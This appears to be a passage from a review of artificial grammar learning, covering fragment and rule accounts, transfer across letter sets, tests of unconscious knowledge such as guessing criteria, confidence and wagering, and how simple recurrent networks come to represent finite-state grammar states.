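| Delta rule, all other letters | 70 to 78 | 0.56 to 0.69 | 0.38 to 0.53 |

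Most of the models could classify the strings well enough, so overall accuracy hardly distinguishes them. Only the delta-rule networks that use the whole string also predicted which grammatical items people find hard.

Dienes worked out that such a network fully accepts any string that can be made by adding and subtracting study strings position by position. For example, taking MTV away from MTVRX leaves RX in the fourth and fifth places, and adding this to VXM gives VXMRX. The single-letter network therefore accepts VXMRX, which is ungrammatical. A network with units for letter pairs avoids this mistake, because no study string contains MR. Thirteen of the 25 grammatical test items are combinations of this kind, and 11 of them were among the 13 that people classified best. This match is slightly less impressive than it sounds, because five of the thirteen combinations are study strings repeated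 in the test, which people may simply have remembered.

The network does not fit neatly into either the rule account or the exemplar account. It contains no explicit rules and stores no strings, but its weights capture regularities that hold across many strings. With the six study strings used here, it could not tell TPPXS from TPPXM, because no study string has an S or an M in fifth place. Dienes also tried a coding in which neighbouring positions overlap, and the model still matched people reasonably well. But in every version the units stand for particular letters, so, as Dienes acknowledged, the network cannot explain what people do when the letters change.

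### Transfer to new letters

In a transfer experiment, people study strings in one set of letters and judge test items in another. The experimenter might replace T, V, P, X, S and M with K, N, R, D, H and L, so that TPPXS becomes KRRDH and TPMXS becomes KRLDH. Reber first used a change of letters in 1969, when he measured how easily people memorised the new strings. Later experimenters asked people to classify the strings, and people typically got 55 to 60 per cent right.

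This seemed to prove the rule account. Knowing that TP and PX are common pairs does not obviously help someone judge KRRDH, which contains neither pair and shares no letters with any string she might remember. Apparently she must know something about the structure that does not depend on particular letters.

Transfer is probably real, though small. Perruchet doubted it because most experimenters had not tested a control group, and untrained people sometimes score as high as transfer groups. Redington and Chater shared the worry but found a few studies that answer it. St. John and Shanks reported 59 per cent for transfer and 51 for controls. In a study by Altmann and colleagues, people trained on letters and tested on musical tones scored 56 per cent, and those trained on tones and tested on letters scored 54, compared with 49 and 50 for controls. Gomez and Schvaneveldt found reliable transfer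 in people who had studied strings but none in people who had studied only isolated pairs.

Even so, people may have done the abstracting during the test rather than while studying, as Perruchet and Pacteau (1991) pointed out in *Implicit Acquisition of Abstract Knowledge About Artificial Grammar*. A person who has memorised CVCPVV and SCPTVV and then has to judge DJDMJJ might recall those strings, notice that each ends in a doubled letter, and accept the new one for that reason. Until then, she would have stored only the strings themselves. Perruchet and Pacteau also cite a result from Mathews and colleagues (1989), whose participants did no better than chance when the letters first changed and improved only after some trials with feedback. If they had already learned a rule that didn't depend on particular letters, they should have been able to use it at once.

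Brooks and Vokey explained transfer similarly, but they thought people compare a new string with whole remembered ones, a process they called abstract analogy. KRRRDH, for example, has the same pattern as TPPPXS: one letter, a second letter three times, then two more different letters. Abstract analogy requires good memory for at least some complete strings.

Redington and Chater showed that stored fragments are enough to classify strings written in new letters. They wrote simple programs that they called toy models. One stores only the letter pairs that occur in the study strings. Given a string in new letters, it searches for a one-to-one translation into the old letters that turns every pair in the string into a stored pair, and it accepts the string if it finds one. Other versions store triples, and some also record which fragments can begin or end a string. The programs do no abstraction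 during the study phase.

The six study strings contain eight different pairs: TP, TX, VP, VX, PP, PX, XS and XM. The following table shows how a program that stores only these pairs judges four items in the new letters, and what changes if it also stores that strings begin with T or V and end with S or M.

| Item in new letters | Original | Pairs only | Pairs plus beginnings and ends |
|---|---|---|---|
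| KRRDH | TPPXS, grammatical | accepts | accepts |
| KRLDH | TPMXS, ungrammatical | rejects | rejects |
| RRDH | PPXS, ungrammatical | accepts | rejects |
| KRRDL | TPPXM, ungrammatical | accepts | accepts |

For KRRDH, the doubled R has to be P, because PP is the only doubled pair in the study strings. K can then be T, D can be X and H can be S, and every pair is familiar. KRLDH has five different letters in a row. The stored pairs allow at most four different letters in a row (T or V, then P, then X, then S or M), so the program finds no translation and rejects the item without having learned any rule about repetition. The program accepts RRDH as PPXS if it has only pairs. If it also requires the first letter to be T or V, it rejects RRDH, since neither of those letters is ever doubled.

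The program accepts KRRDL by reading L as S. Someone who knew the entire grammar but had no key to the new letters would also have to accept it, because KRRDL has exactly the same pattern as KRRDH, so accepting it is not a weakness of fragments. A test containing KRRDH, NRRDL, KRRDL and NRRDH would not help them find the key, since the first two items are grammatical if H stands for S and the last two if H stands for M. Changing the letters here removes the link between the first and last letters, the most interesting feature of the example grammar, and preserves mostly the pattern of repetitions.

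The new letters can be easy to translate when the grammar is richer and each old letter is always replaced by the same new one. In Redington and Chater's example, all the study strings begin with MS, MV or VX, and the first three test items are JDHBHF, BFHHHH and JBHFJ. B appears as the first letter of one test item and the second letter of another. In the study openings, only V appears in both positions. If all three test openings are legal, B must therefore be V, and J, which comes before it, must be M. Then D is S, F is X, and H is R, the only letter left. Someone who remembers only how the study strings began could thus translate all the later items.

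Redington and Chater ran their programs on the strings from the published experiments. The table compares the programs' results with the percentages that people got right when the test strings used new letters.

| Experiment | People | Pairs | Triples | Triples, with beginnings and ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brooks and Vokey | 56 | 50 | 62 | 67 |
| St. John and Shanks | 59 | 50 | 68 | 72 |
| Whittlesea and Dorken, fifth experiment | 53 | 50 | 51 | 67 |
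| Altmann and colleagues, letters and tones | 55 | 51 | 53 | 66 |
| Altmann and colleagues, spoken syllables to symbols | 58 | 53 | 61 | 70 |
| Altmann and colleagues, symbols to written syllables | 65 | 52 | 58 | 59 |

Programs that use only pairs score at or near chance because pairs leave too many possible translations. This agrees with Gomez and Schvaneveldt's finding that people who study isolated pairs show no transfer. Programs that use triples with marked beginnings and ends score higher than people in five of the six cases, often by ten points or more. This is not a problem, since people presumably remember only some of the triples.

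In the last row, people scored 65 per cent and none of the 15 programs scored above 61. This counts less against the programs than it seems to, because they had to find a new translation for every item, while the participants could use the same one throughout. When the letters were unchanged, triples gave 83 per cent, which is roughly the most a program could achieve once it had found the right translation. Redington and Chater claimed that transfer can occur without abstract knowledge from the study phase, and the results establish this. They did not claim that people follow the programs' procedure.

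People can also score above chance by noticing a single fact about the strings. Shanks and St. John noted that no string in the most widely used grammar begins with a doubled letter. A person who rejects only the test strings that do will get 58 per cent right, whatever letters the strings use. This knowledge is abstract in that it applies to any letters, but it is much less than knowledge of the grammar.

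### Rules that chunks cannot capture

To test whether people can learn a rule itself, an experimenter needs a grammar in which knowing chunks doesn't help, and a biconditional grammar comes close. Its strings have eight letters, and each of the last four is the fixed partner of the letter four places before it. If T is paired with S, V with M and P with X, a string that starts with TVPP must end with SMXX, and one that starts with XTTM must end with PSSV.

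The first four letters can be anything, so there are 6⁴ = 1,296 grammatical strings. Because partners stand four places apart, no run of two, three or four letters is illegal. Resemblance to whole strings doesn't help much either. An ungrammatical item can differ from a study string by only one letter, while a new grammatical string always differs by at least two, so a person who relies on resemblance may well prefer the ungrammatical item.

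Mathews and colleagues compared a biconditional grammar with a finite-state one. Some participants did a memory task with the strings, and others tried to discover the rules by correcting flawed strings. Both groups learned the finite-state grammar, but only those searching for rules learned the biconditional one. Shanks, Johnstone and Staggs (1997) found a similar result in *Abstraction Processes in Artificial Grammar Learning*. People who had treated the task as breaking a code could tell grammatical biconditional strings from ungrammatical ones, but people who had only memorised strings could not.

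This is roughly what the fragment account predicts. People who only memorise learn the grammar that chunks can capture and fail to learn the biconditional one. The rule account has more trouble explaining this result, since a biconditional grammar is easy to write down (the one above needs three pairs of partners and a distance) and a mechanism for abstracting rules might be expected to find it. But people may abstract some kinds of rule more readily than others, and rules that pair arbitrary consonants may be hard to abstract.

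Ling, Zheng and colleagues (2018), in *Cross-cultural differences in implicit learning of chunks versus symmetries*, raise this objection and report results that support it. They used strings of ten spoken Chinese syllables. Traditional Chinese poetics divides the tones of such syllables into two classes, ping (level) and ze (oblique). The tone classes in the second half of each string were the opposite of those in the first, so ze, ping, ping, ze, ping was followed by ping, ze, ze, ping, ze. Ling and colleagues call this an inversion, a kind of symmetry. It has the same form as a biconditional grammar, with ping and ze as partners five places apart.

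Participants heard 48 such strings three times each and silently repeated them. They then judged 64 new ones, half of which broke the rule in two of the five places. Ling and colleagues balanced the grammatical and ungrammatical items for chunk strength, and no test string repeated a pattern of tone classes from the training. Seventeen Chinese students got 54 per cent right, and 17 Western exchange students got 53. Both scores were low but reliably above chance. Jiang and colleagues had earlier found a similar result with Chinese participants.

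So people can sometimes learn a relation between distant elements without being told to look for one, even when chunks don't help. Several things may have made this rule easier to learn than a biconditional grammar of letters. It involves two classes instead of six letters, a pause separated the halves, and the material was speech, in which people may be more sensitive to symmetry than in rows of consonants. Ling and colleagues did not test these possibilities separately.

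Their other two experiments crossed the inversion with chunk strength, so that participants could use either or both. In the second experiment, the Chinese students used both but relied more on the inversion. The Western students used chunks, and the data did not settle whether they also used the inversion. Many of the participants had learned Tang dynasty poems at school, and such tone patterns occur in those poems, so the third experiment applied the inversion to the syllables *guo* and *you* and left the tones to form the chunks. The Chinese students again relied more on the inversion, but the difference between the two groups was less certain, and each group had only 16 or 17 people. Ling and colleagues attribute the difference to a broader cultural tendency to attend to wholes over parts. The samples seem to me small for such a broad explanation, and the first experiment matters more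 for the question of what people can learn.

### Strings beyond finite-state grammars

In a finite-state grammar, the current state has to record everything about the earlier letters that affects what can follow. This is why the example grammar needs two P loops, one for strings that began with T and one for strings that began with V. An inversion with five syllables in each half has 2⁵ = 32 possible first halves, so its diagram needs 32 states at the midpoint, one for each. If the halves can be any length, no finite diagram is large enough.

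Rohrmeier, Dienes and colleagues, in *Implicit learning and recursion*, explain the difference with a simpler case, strings of any number of As followed by the same number of Bs. Two rewriting rules generate all of them:

- S → A S B
- S → nothing

Applying the first rule three times and then the second gives AAABBB. The grammar is context-free, which makes it more powerful than a finite-state one, because a rule can add letters on both sides of a symbol that can be expanded again. Context-free grammars can also produce mirror symmetries, in which the second half repeats the first in reverse order. A still more powerful type is needed to repeat the elements in the same order, as in an inversion, which also exchanges the tone classes.

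Experiments use strings of limited length, and up to any fixed length a finite-state diagram can produce the same strings as a context-free or more powerful grammar. Strictly speaking, then, no finite set of answers can prove that someone has such a grammar in mind. In Ling and colleagues' experiments, for example, every string had ten syllables, so a list of 32 patterns of tone classes would cover them all. Participants had heard only 16 of these patterns in training, however, so a list of what they had heard would not have covered all the strings.

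Rohrmeier and colleagues therefore argue from parsimony. Suppose people trained on AB and AABB also accept AAABBB and AAAABBBB. The two rules above would explain this more simply than a finite-state diagram with extra states for lengths the people never encountered. Accepting the longer strings would be good evidence that people had learned something more general than the fragments and strings they had studied. It would not show that they represent a recursive rule, since counting the As and crossing one off for each B would produce the same answers.

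### What finite-state strings can decide

Standard experiments with finite-state grammars can rarely provide evidence of that kind because, as Ling and colleagues note, allowable chunks capture most of the structure. In most of these grammars, the last one or two letters nearly determine the current state, and therefore which letters can come next. A person who has learned which letters can follow which has learned most of the grammar, even if she has nothing like the diagram in mind. Redington and Chater's program with stored letter pairs and permitted beginnings correctly classifies 96 per cent of the items on the most widely used list of strings. Complete knowledge of the grammar would add only four points, and participants average about 63 per cent.

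Finite-state strings are more useful for finding out which surface features people rely on, provided the experimenter varies those features separately. The results so far suggest that people learn fragments and something about where they belong in a string. They don't rule out that people also learn some rules, because someone who knew a few rules would mostly give the same answers as someone who knew a fair number of fragments. Their answers would differ on only a few items, such as TPPXM, in which every fragment is familiar but distant letters conflict, and the usual grammars provide few items of this kind.

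## How experiments test whether the knowledge is unconscious

Reber called the learning implicit because his participants could not state the rules, but people who rely on fragments may not have learned any rules. They might still be able to report the fragments, or at least know that they were doing better than guessing. Psychologists have tested for both, using methods that range from interviews to having participants bet on each answer.

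### Asking people to describe what they know

Reber interviewed participants in several studies and concluded that they could describe some but not all of what they had learned. Part of his evidence, from the 1977 study with Lewis, was that people sometimes called a letter acceptable in a certain position although they had correctly rejected a string whose only mistake was that letter. Dienes, Broadbent and Berry (1991), in *Implicit and Explicit Knowledge Bases in Artificial Grammar Learning*, reply that there may be no contradiction. If someone says that any string can end in XM but has rejected TPPXM, she may know more about endings than she can say. But she may instead have rejected it because she wrongly believes that grammatical strings never contain a doubled letter. A researcher can only tell which explanation is right by applying everything she said to every test item.

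In 1989, Mathews and colleagues had participants judge strings with feedback and, after every ten, give complete instructions for judging them. Partners who had not studied any strings then followed the instructions. The partners did better than chance and improved as the participants did, but they always scored lower. This could mean that participants knew things they couldn't put into words, but the partners may also have applied the instructions badly. In a different task, Stanley and colleagues found that people given an almost perfect rule still reached only 60 per cent.

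Dienes, Broadbent and Berry avoided this problem by applying the participants' rules themselves. In their first experiment, 40 volunteers memorised strings for ten minutes or more, judged 50 test items twice, and then described how they had decided, including any rules they were unsure of. The researchers calculated the score those rules would give, counting an item as half right if no rule applied to it. Suppose a participant's only rule is that strings must begin with T or V, and the test items are TPPXS, VPPXM, TPPXM and PPXS. The rule correctly rejects PPXS but does not settle the other three, so the predicted score is 2.5 out of 4, or 62.5 per cent. If she regularly scores higher than that, she is using something she did not mention.

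Participants then took a letter-by-letter test. The experimenter showed them the first zero to five letters of a string and asked, for each letter of the grammar, whether it could come next and how sure they were. After TP in the example grammar, only two of the six letters, P and X, can come next. The researchers used each person's answers to predict how she would classify whole strings. Each letter in a string raised the string's score if she had said it could come next and lowered it if she had said it could not, in proportion to her confidence. They predicted that she would accept the strings that scored above average.

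One group in the first experiment also studied ungrammatical strings, which were shown in red. In the second experiment, 40 of the 60 volunteers had to call out a random digit every two seconds while they studied. The table gives the percentages of correct answers.

| Study phase | Actual score | Predicted from stated rules | Predicted from letter-by-letter answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical strings only | 65 | 55 | 63 |
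| Grammatical and ungrammatical strings | 60 | 52 | 59 |
| Second experiment, full attention | 69 | 57 | 67 |
| Second experiment, random digits | 62 | 52 | 60 |

The rules participants stated predict scores 8 to 12 points below their actual scores, and their letter-by-letter answers predict scores at most two points below. Participants therefore knew things they had not mentioned, but they could use that knowledge when asked about a single letter, without seeing a complete string. Reber and Allen had claimed that people are unaware of which aspects of a string lead to their decision. Dienes, Broadbent and Berry concluded that the knowledge is not implicit in that sense.

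They also suggested an ordinary explanation for the gap. By their count, a five-letter string contains up to 15 useful associations between letters. A participant may hold many of these with little confidence, and people generally recall less than they can recognise. Calling out digits lowered all three measures by similar amounts, as expected if all three depended on the same knowledge.

### Asking about the right things

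Shanks and St. John (1994), in *Characteristics of dissociable human learning systems*, developed such doubts into a general case against unconscious learning. They set two conditions for a test of awareness, which Dienes and Berry (1997) summarise in *Implicit learning: Below the subjective threshold*. The information criterion requires the test to ask about the knowledge people actually used, so a question about rules fails it if they used letter pairs. The sensitivity criterion requires the test to detect all the relevant conscious knowledge. An open interview fails it because people leave out what they are unsure of, and may remember more when they try again. Shanks and St. John reviewed experiments on artificial grammars, conditioning, reaction times and subliminal stimuli, and concluded that none of these fields had satisfactorily established unconscious learning.

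The best example of a test that seems to meet both conditions comes from Dulany, Carlson and Dewey in 1984. They asked participants to mark the part of each string that made it right or wrong. The researchers then calculated the validity of each marked feature, the proportion of test strings with that feature that belong in the category the participant chose. Suppose the test consists of TPPXS, VPPXM, TPPXM and TPMXS. If a participant rejects TPMXS and marks MX, the validity is 1, because the only string that contains MX is ungrammatical. If she accepts TPPXM and marks XM, the validity is 0.5, because only one of the two strings that end in XM is grammatical.

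The average validity of the features a person marked predicted the proportion of strings that person got right, with no significant error. People whose features had an average validity of 0.6 got about 60 per cent right. The features participants marked were therefore enough to explain their scores without assuming any unconscious knowledge.

However, pointing at a feature may not require conscious knowledge of it. A participant might mark MX only because it looks odd, without knowing why, just as she may not know why the whole string looks odd. Researchers disagree about how to classify such tests. Reber treated grammaticality judgements as a measure of implicit knowledge, while Willingham and colleagues used a similar judgement as a measure of explicit knowledge in another task. A test that meets the sensitivity criterion by detecting everything a person knows may well detect unconscious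 knowledge too, in which case it cannot show that the knowledge is conscious.

Dienes and Berry accept that people's knowledge of artificial grammars is above the objective threshold, since people do better than chance when asked about it directly. They propose using the subjective threshold instead, which they take from research on subliminal perception, where people sometimes insist that they are guessing whether a stimulus appeared yet are right more often than chance. Knowledge is below the subjective threshold if a person has it without knowing that she does. This seems closer to what most people mean by "unconscious", and researchers can test for it by asking people how confident they are.

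### Guesses, confidence and bets

The guessing criterion uses only the answers that a participant calls pure guesses. If she gets significantly more than half of them right, she has knowledge that she does not know she has. Suppose she judges 100 strings, says she is guessing on 40, and gets 28 of those right. Someone who was really guessing would get 20 right on average, with a standard deviation of about 3.2, so 28 is about two and a half standard deviations above that average.

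The zero-correlation criterion, which Chan introduced in 1992, uses all the answers. People who can tell when they know something should be more confident when they are right. If confidence is unrelated to accuracy, they apparently can't tell. The usual measure is the average confidence for correct answers minus the average for incorrect ones. Here are two invented participants who each give 50 answers with 60 per cent confidence and 50 with 80 per cent confidence:

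| | Correct at 60% confidence | Correct at 80% confidence | Average confidence when right | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 33 of 50 | 33 of 50 | 70.0 | 70.0 |
| Ben | 27 of 50 | 39 of 50 | 71.8 | 66.5 |

Anna and Ben each get 66 of 100 strings right. Anna's confidence has no relation to her accuracy, so her knowledge counts as unconscious by this criterion. Ben has a difference of 5.3 points, so he has some idea of when he knows the answer.

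Dienes, Altmann and colleagues (1995), in *Unconscious Knowledge of Artificial Grammars Is Applied Strategically*, found that people classify strings well above chance even when they believe they are guessing. Dienes and Scott (2005), in *Measuring unconscious knowledge*, had 80 people judge 60 strings and rate their confidence from 50 per cent, for a pure guess, to 100. Overall, they got 66 per cent right. When they gave a rating of 50, they got 57 per cent right, which was significantly above chance. They would get the same score by knowing about one answer in seven and guessing the rest. Average confidence was 69 per cent for correct answers and 66 for incorrect ones, a small but reliable difference.

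This experiment therefore met the guessing criterion but not the zero-correlation criterion, which Dienes and Scott say is the typical result. These results are compatible because a person can be aware that she knows some of the answers while getting others right without realising it.

One objection is that participants may say "guess" when they have a faint hunch that doesn't seem worth mentioning. Dienes and Scott's data give this some support. When participants chose "guess" from a list of reasons for their answer, they still rated their confidence at 56 per cent on average, although the instructions had defined a guess as no better than flipping a coin.

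Tymann and Dienes tested the objection that some reported guesses are really hunches by telling participants that they were underconfident. Participants then called fewer answers guesses, but the percentage correct among the remaining guesses did not change. If the guesses had included hunches that people could recognise, they should have stopped calling those answers guesses, and the remaining guesses should have been less accurate. Apparently they couldn't tell their good guesses from their bad ones. This answers the objection fairly well, though it does not rule out hunches too weak for people to rank.

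Confidence ratings also give participants little reason to answer carefully. In 2007, Persaud, McLeod and Cowey proposed having them bet money instead. After each judgement, participants bet a small or a large amount, which they win if they are right and lose if they are wrong. In the artificial grammar experiment, participants classified strings well above chance but often failed to bet high when they were right. Persaud and colleagues took this as evidence that the participants were not aware of their knowledge.

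People may also bet low because they dislike losing, an objection that Schurger and Sher raised in 2008. Suppose the stakes are £1 and £2, and a participant is consciously 60 per cent sure of her answer. The small bet earns her 20p on average and the large one 40p, so she should bet high. But if losing a pound feels twice as bad as winning one feels good, she will prefer the small bet unless she is more than two thirds sure. Her low bet would then make her conscious knowledge look unconscious.

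A later version of the betting test removes the risk of loss. The participant chooses whether to try for a prize with her own answer or with a draw from a pack in which half the cards win. If she thinks her answer is even slightly more likely to be right than wrong, she should choose it, however much she hates losing. This makes betting a more credible measure of whether people know that their answer is right, but it still doesn't show whether they know why.

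### Knowing that a string is wrong and knowing why

Dienes and Scott call these judgement knowledge and structural knowledge. Judgement knowledge is knowing whether a particular string is grammatical, for example that TPPXM is not. Structural knowledge is what the judgement is based on, such as the rule that strings beginning with T end in S, a memory of TPXS, or a sense of which pairs are common. Either kind can be conscious or unconscious. The distinction resembles the one Reber drew between functional and epistemic awareness. In his example of ordinary speech, people's judgement knowledge is conscious and their structural knowledge is not. The distinction also shows why confidence can be misleading. Someone who is sure of her right answers and unsure of her wrong ones shows no unconscious knowledge by either the guessing or the zero-correlation criterion, even if she could not explain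 any of her answers.

Dienes and Scott measured structural knowledge by asking participants what they based each judgement on. The options were a guess, intuition, rules they could state, memory of the study strings, and knowledge from before the experiment, though hardly anyone chose the last. "Intuition" meant that they had some confidence in the answer but no idea why it was right. Dienes and Scott counted guesses and intuitions as signs of unconscious structural knowledge, and rules and memories as signs of conscious knowledge.

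In their first experiment, 25 people copied out 18 strings and then judged 58 items twice, in a crossover design with two grammars. They attributed 81 per cent of their answers to guessing or intuition. Those answers were 65 per cent correct, compared with 76 per cent for answers based on rules or memory. (The 65 per cent is for guesses and intuitions together, so it is not a result for the guessing criterion, although the guesses alone were also above chance.)

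To check that these categories reflected more than how people like to describe themselves, Dienes and Scott tested whether the answers also differed in other ways. Reber had predicted that people using conscious knowledge would repeat the same mistake when they saw an item again, because they would apply the same wrong rule. The results matched his prediction, although only ten participants had enough answers of both types for the comparison.

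In the second experiment, some people called out random numbers during the study phase. This did not affect the accuracy of guesses and intuitions, which stayed around 60 per cent. Answers based on rules or memory were usually more than 70 per cent correct, but fell to 60 per cent among people who had both searched for rules and called out numbers. Some of these effects only just reached statistical significance. Calling out numbers had no reliable effect on overall scores, unlike in the 1991 experiments. Dienes and Scott suspect their participants took the number task less seriously.

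The method still relies on people's own account of why they answered. Someone who accepts TPPXS because TP looks familiar might tick "intuition" or "memory", depending on whether she notices where the familiarity comes from. A sceptic could say that the letter-by-letter test would show that she knew about TP. Dienes and Scott would reply that she was not aware of using that knowledge, a claim the letter-by-letter test does not address.

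### Looking for rules and talking about them

If people have separate implicit and explicit ways of learning, experimenters should be able to switch them from one to the other. Reber reported in 1976 that people told to look for rules classified strings worse than people who had only memorised examples. This suggested that deliberate analysis interferes with implicit learning.

Later experiments did not confirm this. Reber and three colleagues found no significant difference in 1980, nor did Dulany and colleagues in 1984 or Mathews and colleagues in 1989. Dienes, Broadbent and Berry gave half the volunteers in their second experiment Reber's original instructions, which said that complex rules determined the order of the letters and that working them out would help. Looking for rules did not change how well people classified strings or help them describe the rules. The experiment had a better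 than 98 per cent chance of detecting an effect as large as Reber's.

In Dienes and Scott's second experiment, people told to look for rules scored about the same overall as people told to memorise, but they attributed about 50 per cent of their answers to rules or memory, compared with 40 per cent for the memorisers. The instruction may therefore change how people arrive at their answers without making the answers more accurate. The similar scores are not very surprising with an ordinary finite-state grammar, because someone who searches for rules will probably notice which letters follow which, and someone who memorises will pick up much the same information. Searching for rules does help with biconditional grammars, where knowing which letters follow which is useless.

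Putting the knowledge into words might interfere with it more than looking for rules does. Fallshore and Schooler reported in 1993 that people who verbalised after studying the strings did worse when the test used new letters. The proposed explanation is that describing something draws attention to the parts that are easy to describe, at the expense of the rest. But the participants in Mathews and colleagues' experiment kept improving even though they had to give instructions after every ten strings. So talking about the strings does not prevent learning, although these participants also had feedback and might have improved faster without the interruptions.

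### Tests that do not mention rules

Another weakness of the standard test as a measure of unconscious knowledge is that experimenters tell participants there are rules and ask them to apply those rules, which encourages them to analyze the strings. Indirect tests avoid this by giving participants a different task that learning should also affect.

Some experiments ask people which strings they like, since people tend to prefer what is familiar. In *Implicit structured sequence learning*, 32 Dutch students saw letter strings and retyped them in daily sessions over five days, with no mention of rules. Before the first session, their likes and dislikes agreed with the grammar at chance, 50 per cent of the time. After the last session, they agreed 65 per cent of the time, about as often as explicit judgements do in other experiments. By then, students liked 73 per cent of grammatical strings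 with high chunk strength and 62 per cent of those with low chunk strength. For ungrammatical strings, the corresponding figures were 41 and 34 per cent.

This shows that learning can affect people's choices even if they never hear about rules, but not that they were unaware of what they had learned. A student might notice that a string looks familiar and like it for that reason. The researchers also scanned the students' brains and found less activity in the medial temporal lobes, which support conscious memory, when the students judged the strings than when they did a simple comparison task. The researchers took this as support for implicit knowledge. But the reduction was very similar on the first day, before the students had learned anything, so it can't be a sign of how they used what they learned later.

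Another option is to test memory, as Karpicke and Pisoni did with immediate memory span. People should find a new string easier to remember if they have learned the patterns it contains. Reber had already found a result of this kind in his first experiment, where participants memorised new grammatical strings more easily as they memorised more of them.

A recent attempt to use recall as a measure was less successful. In *Assessing serial recall as a measure of artificial grammar learning* (2024), people saw sequences of five shapes and reproduced them by clicking the shapes in order. Neither the 22 participants in the laboratory nor the 43 online recalled grammatical sequences better than ungrammatical ones. Their recall of grammatical sequences improved more over the session, but only because it started worse, as people were at first reluctant to click the same shape twice and the grammatical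 sequences contained more repetitions.

When the same people later judged whether sequences followed the pattern, they scored 59 and then 65 per cent in the laboratory, and 55 and then 58 per cent online. The explicit judgement tests thus detected learning, while the supposedly more implicit recall test did not. The recall test may have been too insensitive, since most of the ungrammatical sequences were made up largely of permitted transitions. Or people may have learned the pattern only afterwards, in the additional study phases before the judgement tests. The experiment cannot distinguish these explanations because everyone did the recall test first.

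The study phase can also encourage deliberate strategies. Lavrova and Scolari (2025), in *Implicit and Explicit Knowledge after Limited Exposure to Artificial Grammars of Various Complexity*, tried to remove every reason for analysing the strings. They told 64 students to expect messages in an alien language and had them retype 50 strings that stayed on the screen, so there was nothing to memorise. The students then judged whether new strings belonged to the language, with no mention of rules.

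The students scored 54 per cent with both a simple and a complex grammar, slightly but reliably above chance. Their least confident answers were 52 per cent correct for the simple grammar and 49 per cent for the complex one, which did not meet the guessing criterion. With the complex grammar, their most confident answers were more accurate, at 59 per cent. Lavrova and Scolari conclude that mere exposure may not be enough to keep learning implicit, and that some students may have started looking for rules on their own.

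The evidence for this is weak. The least confident answer students could give was that a string "probably" did or did not belong to the language, so they could not say that they were guessing. They also scored only 54 per cent overall, which left very little knowledge of any kind to detect, and none of them could describe a meaningful pattern. The participants in Dienes and Scott's first experiment also copied strings while looking at them. They scored 64 per cent and attributed most of their answers to guessing or intuition, so copying alone does not seem to make learning explicit.

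### One kind of knowledge or two

Researchers disagree partly about who bears the burden of proof. Dienes and Berry observe that Dulany and colleagues and Shanks and St. John treat knowledge as conscious until someone shows otherwise. Reber assumes the opposite, because animals were learning long before anything like human self-awareness evolved. Dienes and Berry offer a more useful proposal, which is that conscious and unconscious knowledge are worth distinguishing if they behave differently.

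Shanks and St. John thought that only one study had come close to showing such a difference. Hayes and Broadbent had people try to make a simulated person friendly, and reported in 1988 that a distracting task interfered with learning in a version of the task that people could describe but not in one that they couldn't. Green and Shanks could not replicate this. Hayes had reported a similar result for artificial grammars, in which a random-number task disrupted learning only in people who were looking for rules. When Dienes, Broadbent and Berry ran their own experiment, it disrupted people who were memorising the strings just as much. They estimated that Hayes's experiment had only a 30 per cent chance of detecting the effect on memorisers, so it probably missed it.

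Dienes and Scott's results are better evidence for two kinds of knowledge, but a sceptic can explain them with one kind that varies in strength. People might tick "rules" or "memory" when a belief about the strings is strong, and "guess" or "intuition" when it is weak. Strong beliefs would make answers more accurate on average. They would also make mistakes more consistent, since someone who firmly misremembers a letter pair will get the same item wrong twice.

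This explanation fits less well with a result from Scott and Dienes (2010), in *Knowledge applied to new domains*. They tested people on strings that used new letters or a different medium from the one studied. Answers that people attributed to random selection were 60 per cent correct, while those they attributed to conscious decisions were no better than chance. If the knowledge behind the two kinds of answer differed only in strength, the answers attributed to conscious decisions should have been more accurate. If the result holds up, it is better evidence for two kinds of knowledge than any from the experiments that kept the original letters.

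## What neural networks learn when trained on finite-state strings

Psychologists can use only people's answers and self-reports to infer what those people have learned. With a neural network, researchers can also examine the internal activity behind each answer, so they can test more directly whether a network that handles strings correctly has formed anything like the grammar's states or has only learned which letters tend to follow which.

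### Simple recurrent networks

The networks that Dienes compared with people took in a whole string at once. Cleeremans, Servan-Schreiber and McClelland (1989), in *Finite State Automata and Simple Recurrent Networks*, used a design by Jeffrey Elman that reads one letter at a time and predicts the next. Between its input and output units lies a layer of hidden units. After each letter, the program copies the activations of the hidden units to a set of context units, which feed back into the hidden layer together with the next letter:

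hₜ = f(Wxₜ + Uhₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the current letter, hₜ is the hidden units' activations, W and U are adjustable weights, and f keeps each activation between 0 and 1. Because hₜ depends on hₜ₋₁, which depends on hₜ₋₂, and so on, hₜ can carry information about every earlier letter, even though the network receives only one letter at a time.

Cleeremans and colleagues used one of Reber's grammars, with the letters T, P, S, X and V, which produces strings such as TXS, PTVV and TSXXTVPS. Each letter appears on two arrows, and different letters can follow it on each. For example, a T at the start leads to S or X, while a later T leads to T or V, so the current letter alone is not enough to predict the next one. The network had three hidden units and trained on 60,000 random strings. After each letter, a learning procedure adjusted the network's weights to reduce its prediction error.

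*Graded State Machines* (Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland, 1991) reports the activations of such a network after training. After TX, the output units for S and X have activations of 0.44 and 0.37, and all the others are below 0.1. After TXX, the active units are T and V, at 0.50 and 0.55. The current letter is X in both cases, but the network makes different predictions, both correct.

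To test the network, Cleeremans and colleagues counted a letter as predicted if its activation was above 0.3, and a string as accepted if the network had predicted every letter in it. Of 70,000 random strings, 0.3 per cent were grammatical, and the network accepted all of these and rejected the rest. This test was fairly easy, since two thirds of such strings break the grammar at the first letter. A harder test used grammatical strings of more than 100 letters, although no training string had been longer than 30. At every step, the network predicted all the permitted letters and no others.

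### States in the hidden layer

Cleeremans and colleagues then recorded the hidden pattern after each letter in a sample of strings and grouped the patterns by similarity. The groups matched the states of the grammar. For instance, an initial P, a second X and a later T all lead to the state from which T or V comes next, and the network produced similar patterns after all three. Within each group, the patterns still varied slightly with the path taken to the state, which a state in a diagram does not record. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues called such networks graded state machines for this reason.

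How closely the network's internal patterns matched the grammar's states depended on the size of the network. A network with 15 hidden units also learned to recognise the grammar perfectly, but only two states had a single pattern each. The other states had several patterns, depending on which arrow had led there. A network with only three units could not keep distinctions that did not help it predict, so it had to merge these patterns.

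A perfect score is poor evidence that a network has formed states. In this grammar, the last two letters always determine the current state, counting the start of the string as a letter. A table listing which letters may follow each pair would pass every test above without grouping the pairs into states. The evidence for states comes from the activation patterns of the hidden units, and it is clear only for the smallest network.

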